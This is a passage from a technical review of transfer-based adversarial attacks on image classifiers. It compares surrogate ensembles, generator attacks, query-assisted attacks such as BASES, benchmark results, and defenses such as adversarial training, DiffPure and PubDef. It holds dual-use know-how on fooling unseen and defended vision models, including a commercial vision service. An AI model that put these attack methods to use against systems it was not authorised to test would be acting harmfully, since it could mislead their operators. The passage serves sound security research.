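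Zhao and colleagues also fed networks the amplified perturbations without the pictures. DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 53.7% of those from the ResNet-50 generator. Much of what the generator adds therefore seems to depend more on the target than on the picture, which makes it similar to a universal perturbation. Like a universal perturbation, each generator also works for only one target, because it doesn't take a target label as input.

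The team tested M3D's examples on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned ten labels for each. The target was among those labels for 23% to 61% of the examples, depending on the target. The highest figure was for "bulldog", where the team also accepted "dog", which would be correct for many ImageNet pictures.

### Generators guided by both families

More recent work aims at transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) presents a method called JAD, which builds on a latent diffusion model, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. JAD trains this generator with attention maps from convolutional and transformer models together. These maps mark the areas a classifier relies on, and the aim is to concentrate the changes on areas that matter to both kinds of model.

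The paper claims higher success rates than existing attacks across diverse architectures. But a transformer victim is only partly unfamiliar if other transformers helped to train the generator. The paper also claims better query efficiency, which matters only to an attacker who can query the victim, so some of its results may not apply to the zero-knowledge setting.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) goes back to optimizing each picture separately, but it changes the picture's code in a pretrained generative model. According to the paper, the model's structure promotes transfer across architectures. This is plausible, because changing the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, which makes it harder to exploit fine noise that only one network reacts to. However, a small change to the code can change some pixels a lot, so the attack has to enforce a per-pixel budget separately.

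### Holding out a surrogate at every step

None of these objectives measures transfer directly, but an attacker can check it on a held-out network. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds this check into the attack. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which a system trains on many small tasks so that it does better on a new one. The attack, MGAA, works on one picture at a time and doesn't train a generator.

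Each round begins with the current image $x_i$ and draws $n+1$ surrogates at random from a pool. The attack takes $K$ steps against the averaged logits of the first $n$, arriving at a temporary image $x_{i,K}$. The remaining surrogate plays the unknown victim. The attack takes one step against it from the temporary image, then applies only that last step to the real one. In its basic form, this gives

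$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \beta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_{n+1}(x_{i,K}, y)\big).$$

So the update follows the gradient of the held-out surrogate, computed where the attack has already raised the loss of the others.

Yuan and colleagues explain the benefit with a first-order expansion for a single inner step of size $\alpha$. With $g_{\text{ens}}$ and $g_{n+1}$ as the gradients of the ensemble and the held-out surrogate,

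$$J_{n+1}(x + \alpha\, g_{\text{ens}}) \approx J_{n+1}(x) + \alpha\; g_{\text{ens}} \cdot g_{n+1}.$$

The last term is larger where the two gradients agree. CWA has the same preference for aligned gradients when its attack takes turns on different surrogates. MGAA's step follows only part of the expression's gradient, since it ignores how $g_{\text{ens}}$ changes with $x$, but swapping the surrogates' roles from round to round roughly makes up for this.

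Yuan and colleagues compared MGAA with attacks that average the logits of all ten surrogates in the pool at every step. The table gives the time per image and the untargeted success rates (%) on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, averaged over two ordinary and four defended victims. MGAA used five surrogates and eight steps in the first part of each round.

| Basic attack | Plain average, 40 steps | MGAA, 10 rounds | MGAA, 40 rounds |
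|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 67.2 (18 s) | 69.7 (23 s) | 70.7 (71 s) |
| With random resizing | 85.1 (22 s) | 86.9 (23 s) | 89.1 (69 s) |
| With resizing and smoothed gradients | 92.1 (19 s) | 94.0 (21 s) | 94.7 (67 s) |

The first two columns are the fairest comparison, since 40 steps on ten networks take 400 gradients and ten rounds of MGAA take 410. MGAA gains roughly 2 points there.

The gains look much larger for targeted attacks. With random resizing, the average success rate over five victims rose from 19.4% with the plain attack to 47.9% with MGAA. But MGAA computed 2.6 times as many gradients, and the plain attack reached the target on its surrogates only 67% of the time, compared with 95% for MGAA. Zhao, Liu and Larson showed in 2020 that targeted attacks keep improving over many more steps than untargeted ones, so a longer plain attack might have closed part of the gap.

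It's also unclear how much the held-out surrogate contributes. Yuan and colleagues found that removing any part of the round lowered success, but they didn't try taking the last step on one of the surrogates already attacked. The gain could instead come from looking ahead before each update, or from drawing different surrogates each time.

They measure alignment directly only once, as the cosine between the finished perturbations and the gradients of three victims. It was 0.113, 0.071 and 0.083 for MGAA, and $-0.104$, $-0.070$ and $-0.084$ for the plain average. The two sets are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, and a negative cosine is odd for perturbations that fool these victims more than 96% of the time. If one set was reported with the wrong sign, the two attacks are about equally well aligned with the victims.

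## How often do the examples fool architectures unlike the surrogates?

Papers that introduce an attack use different surrogates, victims and settings, so their success rates are hard to compare. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests published attacks under the same conditions, and its victims include networks whose architectures differ from those of the surrogates.

Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as their only surrogate. The ensemble attacks used four convolutional networks, ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Four of the undefended victim models, ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, use attention between patches. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and the other three borrow from convolutional designs. PiT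 lowers the resolution from stage to stage, Swin confines attention to small windows, and Visformer mixes attention with convolution.

### Untargeted attacks on transformers

The table shows the percentage of untargeted examples that fooled each of these four victims, with the average in the last column. The first row is an attack on ResNet-50 alone, and the others come from the benchmark's comparison of ensemble attacks.

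| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 only | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
| Plain ensemble | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| SVRE | 31.5 | 49.7 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 32.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| SMER | 33.0 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 55.3 |
| CWA | 23.9 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| MBA | 53.7 | 60.7 | 87.3 | 82.1 | 71.0 |

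Using four surrogates instead of one more than doubles the success rate. On average, four convolutional surrogates fool transformers about as often as MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fools the other three convolutional networks, which is 49.6% of the time. The rate varies widely between transformers, though, and the plain ensemble fools Visformer two times in three but ViT only one time in three.

An architecture's name doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to fool. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* used the same basic attack, budget and number of steps as the benchmark, and also used four convolutional surrogates. It reported success rates of 54.7% on ViT-B and 52.0% on Swin-B, so the standard transformer was slightly easier to fool than the Swin, while in the benchmark it was much harder. The two tests used different surrogates, and their victims may also have been trained differently.

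### Equal weights are hard to beat

Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting the surrogates equally is suboptimal, and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform a plain ensemble. Their results hardly support this. On the four transformers, SMER is 0.9 points ahead of the plain ensemble, SVRE and AdaEA are slightly behind, and CWA is almost 15 points behind. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% on one victim is uncertain by about 3 points either way from sampling error alone. The attacks all used the same images, so differences between them are somewhat more reliable than that, but a lead of 0.9 points is still weak evidence.

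The benchmark's overall averages don't support the claim either. The plain ensemble averages 66.8%, AdaEA 67.1%, SVRE 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%, so only AdaEA beats the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points.

These averages are also misleading as a measure of transfer, because four of the 13 networks they cover (eight undefended and five defended) are the ensemble's own surrogates, which it fools at least 99.4% of the time. Without them, the plain ensemble's average falls from 66.8% to 52.2%. An attack on ResNet-50 alone has only one surrogate among the 13, so the published averages overstate the ensembles' advantage over it. The plain ensemble leads MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 by 28.5 points in those averages, but by 24.5 points on the nine networks that neither attack used.

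The more elaborate methods have done better in other tests. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, SVRE and SMER beat a plain ensemble of four by 7 to 8 points, and Zou and colleagues found SMER 9 points ahead on transformers when two of the four surrogates were transformers. So the way the attacker combines the networks probably matters for some ensembles and not for others, and an attacker who can't test on the victim doesn't know which case applies.

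CWA's result may reflect the settings more than the method. It fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, the lowest rate of any method that attacked all four networks. CWA ran for ten steps, which may be too few for an attack that takes tiny steps on one network after another. *Scaling Laws* ran it for 40.

MBA, which draws different sets of parameters for a fine-tuned network, is the main exception. According to the benchmark, every ensemble attack used the four surrogates together, but MBA probably used ResNet-50 alone. In the targeted test, MBA's examples made ResNet-50 predict the target label 97.1% of the time, but Inception-v3 only 39.4%. The plain ensemble, whose surrogates included Inception-v3, reached 98.9% on that network.

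Ghost networks and LGV show the same pattern. Ghost examples fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%, a rate far too low for Inception-v3 to have been a surrogate in an untargeted attack. Wang and colleagues attribute ghost networks' weak transfer to a lack of diversity among the disturbed copies. That explanation is incomplete if MBA, the most successful attack in the comparison, is also built from a single network. How the disturbance changes the gradients may matter more than the number of architectures in the ensemble.

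### One surrogate against four

Many attacks in the benchmark certainly used only ResNet-50, and some of them fool the four transformers much more often than the plain ensemble does (54.4%).

| Attack on one ResNet-50 | What it adds | Average on the four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 22.8 |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 40.5 |
| SIA | Different transformations for different blocks of the image | 74.2 |
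| L2T | A learned combination of transformations at each step | 79.6 |
| MEF | A search for flat regions of the loss | 81.6 |
| DRA | Fine-tuning of the surrogate to fit the distribution of the pictures | 82.0 |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations together | 94.8 |

With only a convolutional surrogate, OPS fools ViT, a transformer, 90.6% of the time, almost three times as often as the plain ensemble does. Most of the difficulty in fooling transformers with convolutional surrogates seems to come from overfitting to the surrogate, and random transformations or a better-prepared surrogate can prevent much of this overfitting.

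Wang and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as a contest between categories, because the techniques can be combined. An attacker can fine-tune each surrogate, transform the image at every step and average over several networks. The ensemble attacks in the benchmark used MI-FGSM without transformations, so the benchmark compares a plain ensemble with a heavily improved single network. Random resizing improved a plain ensemble in Zou and colleagues' tests, and stronger transformations would presumably improve it further.

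Another reason for caution is that the attacks may need different amounts of computation. Many recent attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation this takes, but their own results give only success rates. An attack that computes many gradients on one network may need more computation than one that computes a single gradient on each of four. DRA also needs computation to fine-tune its surrogate.

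Still, the results undermine the idea that an attacker needs several architectures to fool an unfamiliar one. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (2025) makes a similar claim for its own attack, CORTA, which reportedly beat the best earlier method by 19.1 percentage points with a single surrogate. The comparison included ensembles and covered both convolutional and transformer victims, but CORTA's developers ran it themselves, so it deserves less weight than the benchmark.

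### From transformers to convolutional networks

Transfer in the other direction, from transformers to convolutional networks, is easier. The benchmark includes attacks that use ViT as the only surrogate and alter how gradients pass through its attention layers. One of them, TGR, fooled the four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time and the other three transformers 68.5%. A second, ATT, reached 70.1% and 75.0%, and a third, FPR, reached 73.1% and 64.2%. Of the three, only ATT fooled the convolutional networks less often than the transformers, and the gap was only 4.9 percentage points.

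Adversarial examples made with SGM, which changes how gradients pass through ResNet-50, fooled the other three convolutional networks 64.9% of the time but the four transformers only 33.9% of the time.

The asymmetry may come as much from weak convolutional victims as from transformers being better surrogates. Some of these victims are easy to fool with almost any adversarial examples. Even single-step FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 about half the time. The benchmark also doesn't report plain MI-FGSM on ViT, so we can't separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the attacks designed for it.

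The benchmark's ensemble has no transformer, although *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* found that adding one greatly raised success on transformer victims. The ensemble's 54.4% is therefore a fair estimate for an ensemble with no model from the victim's family, but probably too low for one that also includes that family.

### Targeted attacks

The plain ensemble's success rate on the four transformers drops to nearly zero when the attack aims for a chosen target label. The table shows the percentage of examples that received the target label. M3D uses a trained generator, and the other attacks take 300 steps per image.

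| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SVRE | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Target logit raised directly, ResNet-50 only | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| MBA | 14.8 | 27.1 | 68.5 | 52.3 |
| M3D | 32.5 | 35.8 | 76.4 | 60.5 |
| L2T, ResNet-50 only | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 |

L2T does best on all four victims, although its developers designed it for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues rank another attack, Everywhere, first among the transformation methods in their text, but L2T beats it on every undefended network in their results. Everywhere reaches 23.0% on ViT and 54.7% on Swin.

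Some of the low success rates look like failures of the attacks themselves. A 300-step attack with full access to a network should nearly always make it predict the target label. But SVRE's examples did this to its own surrogates only 9% to 50% of the time, and AdaEA's did it to VGG-16 only 0.5% of the time. Even the attack that raises the target's logit on ResNet-50 succeeded on that network only 57.2% of the time. These methods, or the settings used for them, didn't work properly in the targeted test, so their results on unfamiliar victims are weak evidence of what a well-run attack could do.

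The plain ensemble reached the target about 99% of the time on three of its surrogates, but only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16. The near-perfect results on three networks give an attacker a false sense of success, because the examples almost never reached the target on the victims.

### Higher targeted rates elsewhere

Several papers report targeted rates far above the plain ensemble's 0% to 1%. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives equal weight to 20 surrogates. Its first attempt, made before any feedback from the victim, reaches the target on 54% of images for VGG-19 and 18% for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. The budget is 16/255, as in the benchmark.

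One difference is the loss. Cai and colleagues average the surrogates' separate losses, and for each surrogate $f$ they use the margin loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y^*) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq y^*} f(x)_j - f(x)_{y^*},\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $f(x)_j$ is the logit for label $j$ and $y^*$ is the target. The inner difference is positive as long as some other label beats the target. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the loss for that network stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero, so the attack concentrates on the networks that still resist. Cai and colleagues report that averaging losses worked better in their experiments than averaging logits or probabilities. This is the opposite of Dong and colleagues' ranking for untargeted attacks, but it fits the two-surrogate example of a targeted attack. The advantage seems to come from the averaging more than from the margin, since cross-entropy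 performed about as well in their tests.

The surrogates differ too. Cai and colleagues use 20 networks from many families, including VGG-13, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B-16, so two surrogates are closely related to their VGG-19 victim and one to ViT-L-16. The benchmark's ensemble contains no network related to any of the four transformers.

The choice of victims explains much of the gap for M3D. Its paper reports success rates of 92% to 94% on ordinary victims, all of them convolutional. The benchmark's rate is similar for VGG-16, at 89.2%, but falls to 59.0% on Inception-v3 and 32.5% on ViT. Both sets of results can be right, but only the benchmark's are much help in estimating how often M3D would fool an unknown architecture.

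The number of steps explains some older differences, but not the plain ensemble's failure here, because the benchmark allowed 300 steps. Extra steps help only if they provide new information. With a fixed set of surrogates and an untransformed image, most of the extra steps may only increase the confidence of networks that are already confident. L2T transforms the image differently at each step, which could explain why it performs so much better with the same 300 steps.

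### Does the attacker need to query the victim?

Cai and colleagues' attack, BASES, doesn't stop after the first attempt. It uses the victim's answers to adjust the weights of the surrogates, and so leaves the zero-knowledge setting. The procedure has two levels. At the inner level, the attack builds an example that minimizes the weighted average of the surrogates' losses. At the outer level, it searches for weights that make such examples work on the victim:

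1. Start with equal weights, build an example and submit it.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
3. Build an example for each set, submit both, and keep the set that gave the lower loss on the victim.
4. Repeat with the next surrogate until an example succeeds or the queries run out.

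The search is cheap because it has only as many dimensions as there are surrogates, whereas an attack that estimates the victim's gradient pixel by pixel has to search a space of 150,528. Cai and colleagues allowed 50 queries at most. These are their results for targeted attacks, with the victims' relatives among the 20 surrogates:

| Victim | Relatives among the surrogates | Success (%) | Average queries |
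|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | VGG-13, VGG-16 | 95.9 | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201 | 99.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | 99.7 | 1.8 |

Earlier query attacks needed 70 to 270 queries per image on the same victims and succeeded less often. But every victim in the table is closely related to at least one network in the ensemble. Cai and colleagues also found that success rose as they increased the number of surrogates from 4 to 10 to 20. Going from 4 to 10 added DenseNet-161 to an ensemble that had no DenseNet, so for DenseNet-121 the larger ensemble was also more closely related to the victim.

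Untargeted attacks relied little on queries, averaging 1.2 per image on all three victims. Any success after the first attempt takes at least two queries, so at least three images in four must have fooled the victim on the first attempt, as in an ordinary transfer attack.

Cai and colleagues also tried BASES on Google Cloud Vision, without knowing its architecture or full list of labels. BASES changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries and a budget of 12/255. This measure is lenient because the service's labels are very broad and overlap, so a switch from one correct label to another would count as a success.

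*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of attack more widely, comparing 15 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same query limits for each. Brau and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations were biased because they neglected how much the choice of surrogates affects transfer, rarely used robust victims, and didn't check whether querying the victim was necessary.

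Brau and colleagues list eight published attacks that combine surrogates with queries. Six used three or four surrogates, one used ten, and BASES used 20. A comparison of their published success rates therefore reflects the number of surrogates as well as the attacks themselves.

To separate these effects, TransferBench fixes the surrogates and victims in advance. The surrogates are similar to the victim in the homogeneous scenario and come from different families from the victim's in the heterogeneous one. A third scenario uses robust victims. These scenarios and further variations make up its 17 settings.

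Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had. Examples trained on surrogates similar to the victim transferred well, while those trained on ensembles from other architecture families did much worse, whichever algorithm was used. With mismatched surrogates, the published methods did worse than the baselines. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogates and victim, not the design of the attack, produced most of the gains in earlier papers.

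More surprisingly, one baseline outperformed the methods that use the victim's answers to refine the weights. It keeps the weights equal and queries the victim only to check whether an example has worked. According to the paper's abstract, refinement brings "little to no benefit".

BASES could improve from 54% to 96% on VGG-19 over 50 queries even if the feedback is worth little. Part of the gain may come from starting each new example from the previous perturbation. By the fiftieth query, the attack has taken many more steps than at the first, and it has also had 50 chances to fool the victim. Both advantages would remain if the attack ignored the victim's scores.

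One of Cai and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They let BASES search for weights that fooled VGG-19, saved the resulting sequence of images, and submitted it to six other networks that returned only a label. The attacker used these labels only to decide when to stop, so the victims had no influence on the images. The attack still succeeded on nearly every image within 50 attempts for five of the six networks, and its success rate on ViT-L-16 rose from 18% to 63%.

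The queries are still useful, since an attacker who gets 50 tries will do much better than one who gets a single try. For the zero-knowledge setting, the relevant numbers are the first-attempt rates, 54% on VGG-19 and 18% on ViT-L-16.

In both benchmarks, more complex ways of combining the surrogates did not reliably beat equal weights. Wang and colleagues tested methods that set the weights or correct the gradients using only the surrogates, and Brau and colleagues tested methods that set the weights using the victim.

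### What inflates the reported rates

Researchers had raised concerns about fairness before. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) introduced TA-Bench, which implements more than 30 attacks in a common framework, and treated the choice of surrogates and victims as a separate question. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared a similar number of transfer attacks. It ranked SIA first for untargeted attacks and a Bayesian attack of the same type as MBA first for targeted ones. SIA and MBA also do well in the 2026 benchmark, though stronger attacks have appeared since.

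An unfair baseline can make a weak method look new and useful. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published as improvements don't beat VMI-FGSM, an older method that averages gradients around the current image. One of them, AI-FGTM, fools the four transformers 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for plain MI-FGSM and 46.7% for VMI-FGSM. Some papers on image transformations compared their method only with attacks that don't transform the image.

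Victims with architectures related to the surrogates' probably inflate success rates the most, as TransferBench and the results for M3D suggest. If one of the surrogates is a ResNeXt-101, a high success rate on ResNeXt-50 mainly shows that the two networks are similar. Reporting results separately for victims from families outside the ensemble would correct this.

Shared training data is harder to avoid. In the benchmark's test on transformers, as in most such experiments, the surrogates and victims were all trained on ImageNet. None of the rates in the benchmark's tables measures how often the examples would fool a victim trained on different pictures.

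The benchmark can't fully remove the effects of tuning on victims either. It fixes the budget and the number of steps, but each attack has other parameters, such as the range of its random transformations. Many earlier papers used the same 1,000 images, often with the same well-known networks as victims. If developers chose their attacks' parameters based on those results, the attacks keep that advantage in the benchmark.

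Some papers also test images with fractional pixel values such as 103.4. A network can process these values, but an ordinary image file holds only whole numbers, so an attacker could not submit the same image as a picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every example as a PNG or JPG file before testing it. Rounding changes a value by at most half a unit, so it should matter little with a perturbation budget of 16 and more with a very small one. JPG compression also discards fine detail and could remove part of the perturbation.

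Two networks with the same name may also have different parameters. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, has released newer versions of its ResNets that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. A paper that attacks the old version may report a higher success rate than one that attacks the new version. Wang and colleagues recommend using the newer versions.

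Studies also define success differently. *BlackboxBench* counts only images on which the alteration changes the victim's answer, while Wang and colleagues' count can include the victim's ordinary mistakes. The difference is small when an attack works well but can be large when it barely works. In Wang and colleagues' results, the weakest attack on ViT, I-FGSM, scores 7.5%, so ViT's error rate on unaltered images is probably no higher than that. If it is close to 7.5%, about half of MI-FGSM's 14.5% on ViT isn't due to the attack. Targeted rates are hardly affected, because a network seldom gives an arbitrary target label by accident.

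Transfer rates also depend on which images are used. Researchers reported in 2021 that transfer varies more between source images than between different adversarial examples made from the same image. Two papers that sample different images can therefore get different rates from the same attack, especially with samples of 100, as in several of Cai and colleagues' tests and in the 2016 experiment. Using one fixed set of images, as Wang and colleagues do, makes the comparison between attacks fairer but doesn't make the rates more typical. An attacker who can choose the image could also pick one that transfers unusually well.

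## How often do they fool networks built to resist attack?

The developers of an unknown network may have trained it to resist adversarial examples or put a filter in front of it. The 2026 benchmark includes five networks defended in these ways, and the same attack can succeed on one and barely affect another.

### How the defenses work

In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

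$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is an attack on each training picture, and the developer updates the parameters to lower the resulting loss. Running an iterated attack at every training step takes a lot of computation, so some developers use a single FGSM step instead. The network can then learn a loss surface on which one step along its own gradient gives only weak examples, while stronger attacks still fool it.

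*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, avoids this by taking the examples from other networks. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a version with three of them. The developer trains $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ in the ordinary way, with different settings from those of $F$, the network that needs protection. For every training picture, the developer uses FGSM to make one adversarial example on each of the three, then trains $F$ to label them all correctly. These examples are useful because they tend to transfer to $F$, and training $F$ can't weaken them because $F$ isn't used to make them.

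Tramèr and colleagues expected this to help against attackers who also build their examples on other networks. According to another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each training batch takes less computation than in standard adversarial training, but the network learns more slowly and ends up slightly less accurate. An attack called R+FGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step, can still fool the network.

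Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all noisy copies would get the same label. Then no change with an $L_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.999$, that length is about 1.5. A perturbation that changes every pixel value of a 224 × 224 picture by the full 16/255 has a length of about 24, far more than the guarantee covers.

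Other defenses clean the picture before passing it to an unchanged classifier. HGD is a denoising network trained to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned picture match its response to the original. NRP is also trained to clean pictures. DiffPure adds noise to mask the perturbation, then reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model.

### Results on the five victims

The table shows Wang and colleagues' untargeted success rates (in per cent) with a budget of 16/255. The ensemble consists of the four convolutional surrogates from the earlier comparison, and all the other attacks use ResNet-50.

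| Victim | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Plain ensemble of four | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 39.7 | 40.6 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 31.4 | 69.4 | 85.7 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 20.6 | 88.9 | 75.3 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 58.5 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 17.9 | 63.0 | 98.1 | 93.2 |

Using four surrogates instead of one raises the fooling rate by 45 percentage points on HGD, but by only 3 on the adversarially trained network, 4 under smoothing and 7 under DiffPure. HGD behaves much like an ordinary network with an unfamiliar architecture. The ensemble fools it about as often as it fools Visformer (67.5%), and OPS fools both nearly every time. This may be because the classifier behind HGD's denoiser is an ordinary one, so any perturbation that survives the denoiser works as usual.

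The 93.8% fooling rate against NRP is suspiciously high. The ensemble fools undefended networks other than its four surrogates at most 67.5% of the time, so the classifier behind NRP may be one of those surrogates or a similar network.

### How much of this is ordinary error?

Many of the apparent successes against the adversarially trained network are probably mistakes it would make without an attack. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, and adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. They don't report this network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the weakest attacks' scores allow a rough estimate. ADA, a generator that fools VGG-16 89.4% of the time, scores only 38.4% on this network, and more than a dozen other attacks score between 39% and 41%. Unless ADA corrects more mistakes than it causes, the network gets at most 38.4%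 of the unaltered pictures wrong. The similar scores suggest that its true error rate isn't much lower.

If the network's error rate without an attack is 38.4%, the plain ensemble fools it on about 8% of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly, and MI-FGSM does so on about 4%. If we instead use I-FGSM's rates as the error without an attack, the ensemble fools the network on about 7% of such pictures under smoothing and 13% under DiffPure. These estimates would be higher if the networks were more accurate than assumed.

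Fenaux and colleagues report that their defended ImageNet victims misclassified 28.3% of unaltered pictures. The strongest attack from ordinary surrogates raised this to 32.0%, and the strongest from a defended surrogate raised it to 36.5%. They call the total error rate "accuracy degradation", though most of it occurs without an attack.

Ordinary error can't explain the results of OPS and DRA. By the same estimate, DRA, using a single surrogate, fools the adversarially trained network on about half of the pictures the network would otherwise get right. But the budget of 16/255 is four times what RobustBench uses on ImageNet, and the network may not have been trained on perturbations that large.

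Targeted attacks are a stricter test because a network's ordinary errors barely affect their success rates. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeed less than 1% of the time on the adversarially trained network and under smoothing, and less than 3% under DiffPure. HGD again resembles an ordinary network, and L2T reaches the target against it 86.8% of the time.

The exception is OPS, with reported targeted success rates of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% under smoothing and 39.1% under DiffPure. Its rate on Inception-v3, which has no defense, is only 27.3%. It would be strange for an attack to steer defended networks more easily than undefended ones, and the first two figures are close to what weak untargeted attacks achieve. The OPS rates for defended networks may therefore count any wrong answer as a success.

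### Up to 64 surrogates

The targeted results in *Scaling Laws* are much more favorable to the attacker. Liu and colleagues built examples on up to 64 ordinary networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on six defended victims. Large ensembles raised the success rate by more than 20 points on adversarially trained networks, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 70 on HGD. Of the other two defenses, one compressed the picture as a JPEG and the other reduced its number of color levels. Success again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates.

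If the gains are measured from one surrogate to 64, each doubling added at least 3 points on the adversarially trained networks, 5 on DiffPure and 12 on HGD. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for defended models, over 10%, and does not explain the difference.

In the benchmark, by contrast, the plain ensemble of four never reached the target on the adversarially trained network or DiffPure, even with twice the budget. The two tests differed in attack method as well as in the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues used CWA with frequency changes and 40 steps, while the benchmark's baseline used MI-FGSM with 300 steps.

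The adversarially trained victims also differ. Liu and colleagues used one from ensemble adversarial training and another, FGSMAT, that was trained on FGSM examples, judging by its name. Training on single-step examples such as FGSM's protects mainly against single-step attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding surrogates can break adversarial training, but their evidence comes from these easier victims. The gain on DiffPure is more impressive because the adversarial examples were trained on ordinary surrogates, which lack DiffPure's random noise.

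### Training against public models

A defender can also prepare for the networks that attackers are likely to use. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can use any public model for the task but can't train or fine-tune a model or run a query attack. Each strategy combines one public model with one known attack algorithm, so $s$ models and $a$ algorithms give $s \times a$ strategies. The defender wants the highest possible accuracy against whichever strategy the attacker chooses.

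In the simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate network against each attack and picks one at random for each input. Suppose there are two attacks, and each network is 95% accurate against the one it trained on and 50% against the other. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker would choose the other attack and accuracy would be 50%. Choosing each network half the time guarantees 72.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the accuracy of each pairing of network and attack for four public models and one attack algorithm, and calculated that the best random choice gives 73.0%.

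A single network trained against all the attacks can do better. PubDef minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(x,y;\theta) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(x_i^{adv}, y;\theta)\Big],$$

where $x_i^{adv}$ is the example from strategy $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, one network reached between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks. As in ensemble adversarial training, the examples come from other networks and don't depend on $\theta$. In practice, the developer can draw one strategy at random at each training step.

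Training against every public model would take too much computation, so the defender needs a varied selection. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a public model was trained mattered most. They took one model from each of four groups: ordinary training, two forms of adversarial training, and training to withstand corrupted pictures. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used only three groups.

PubDef was tested with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without an attack and then under the most damaging pairing of model and algorithm. The middle column shows the best published adversarially trained network with the same architecture as PubDef.

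| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 0.0 | 85.3 / 68.8 | 96.1 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 76.2 / 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 36.2 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

On ImageNet, PubDef lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 2 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 17. The test is also harsh in that it assumes the attacker picks the best combination for each victim, which someone in the zero-knowledge setting couldn't do.

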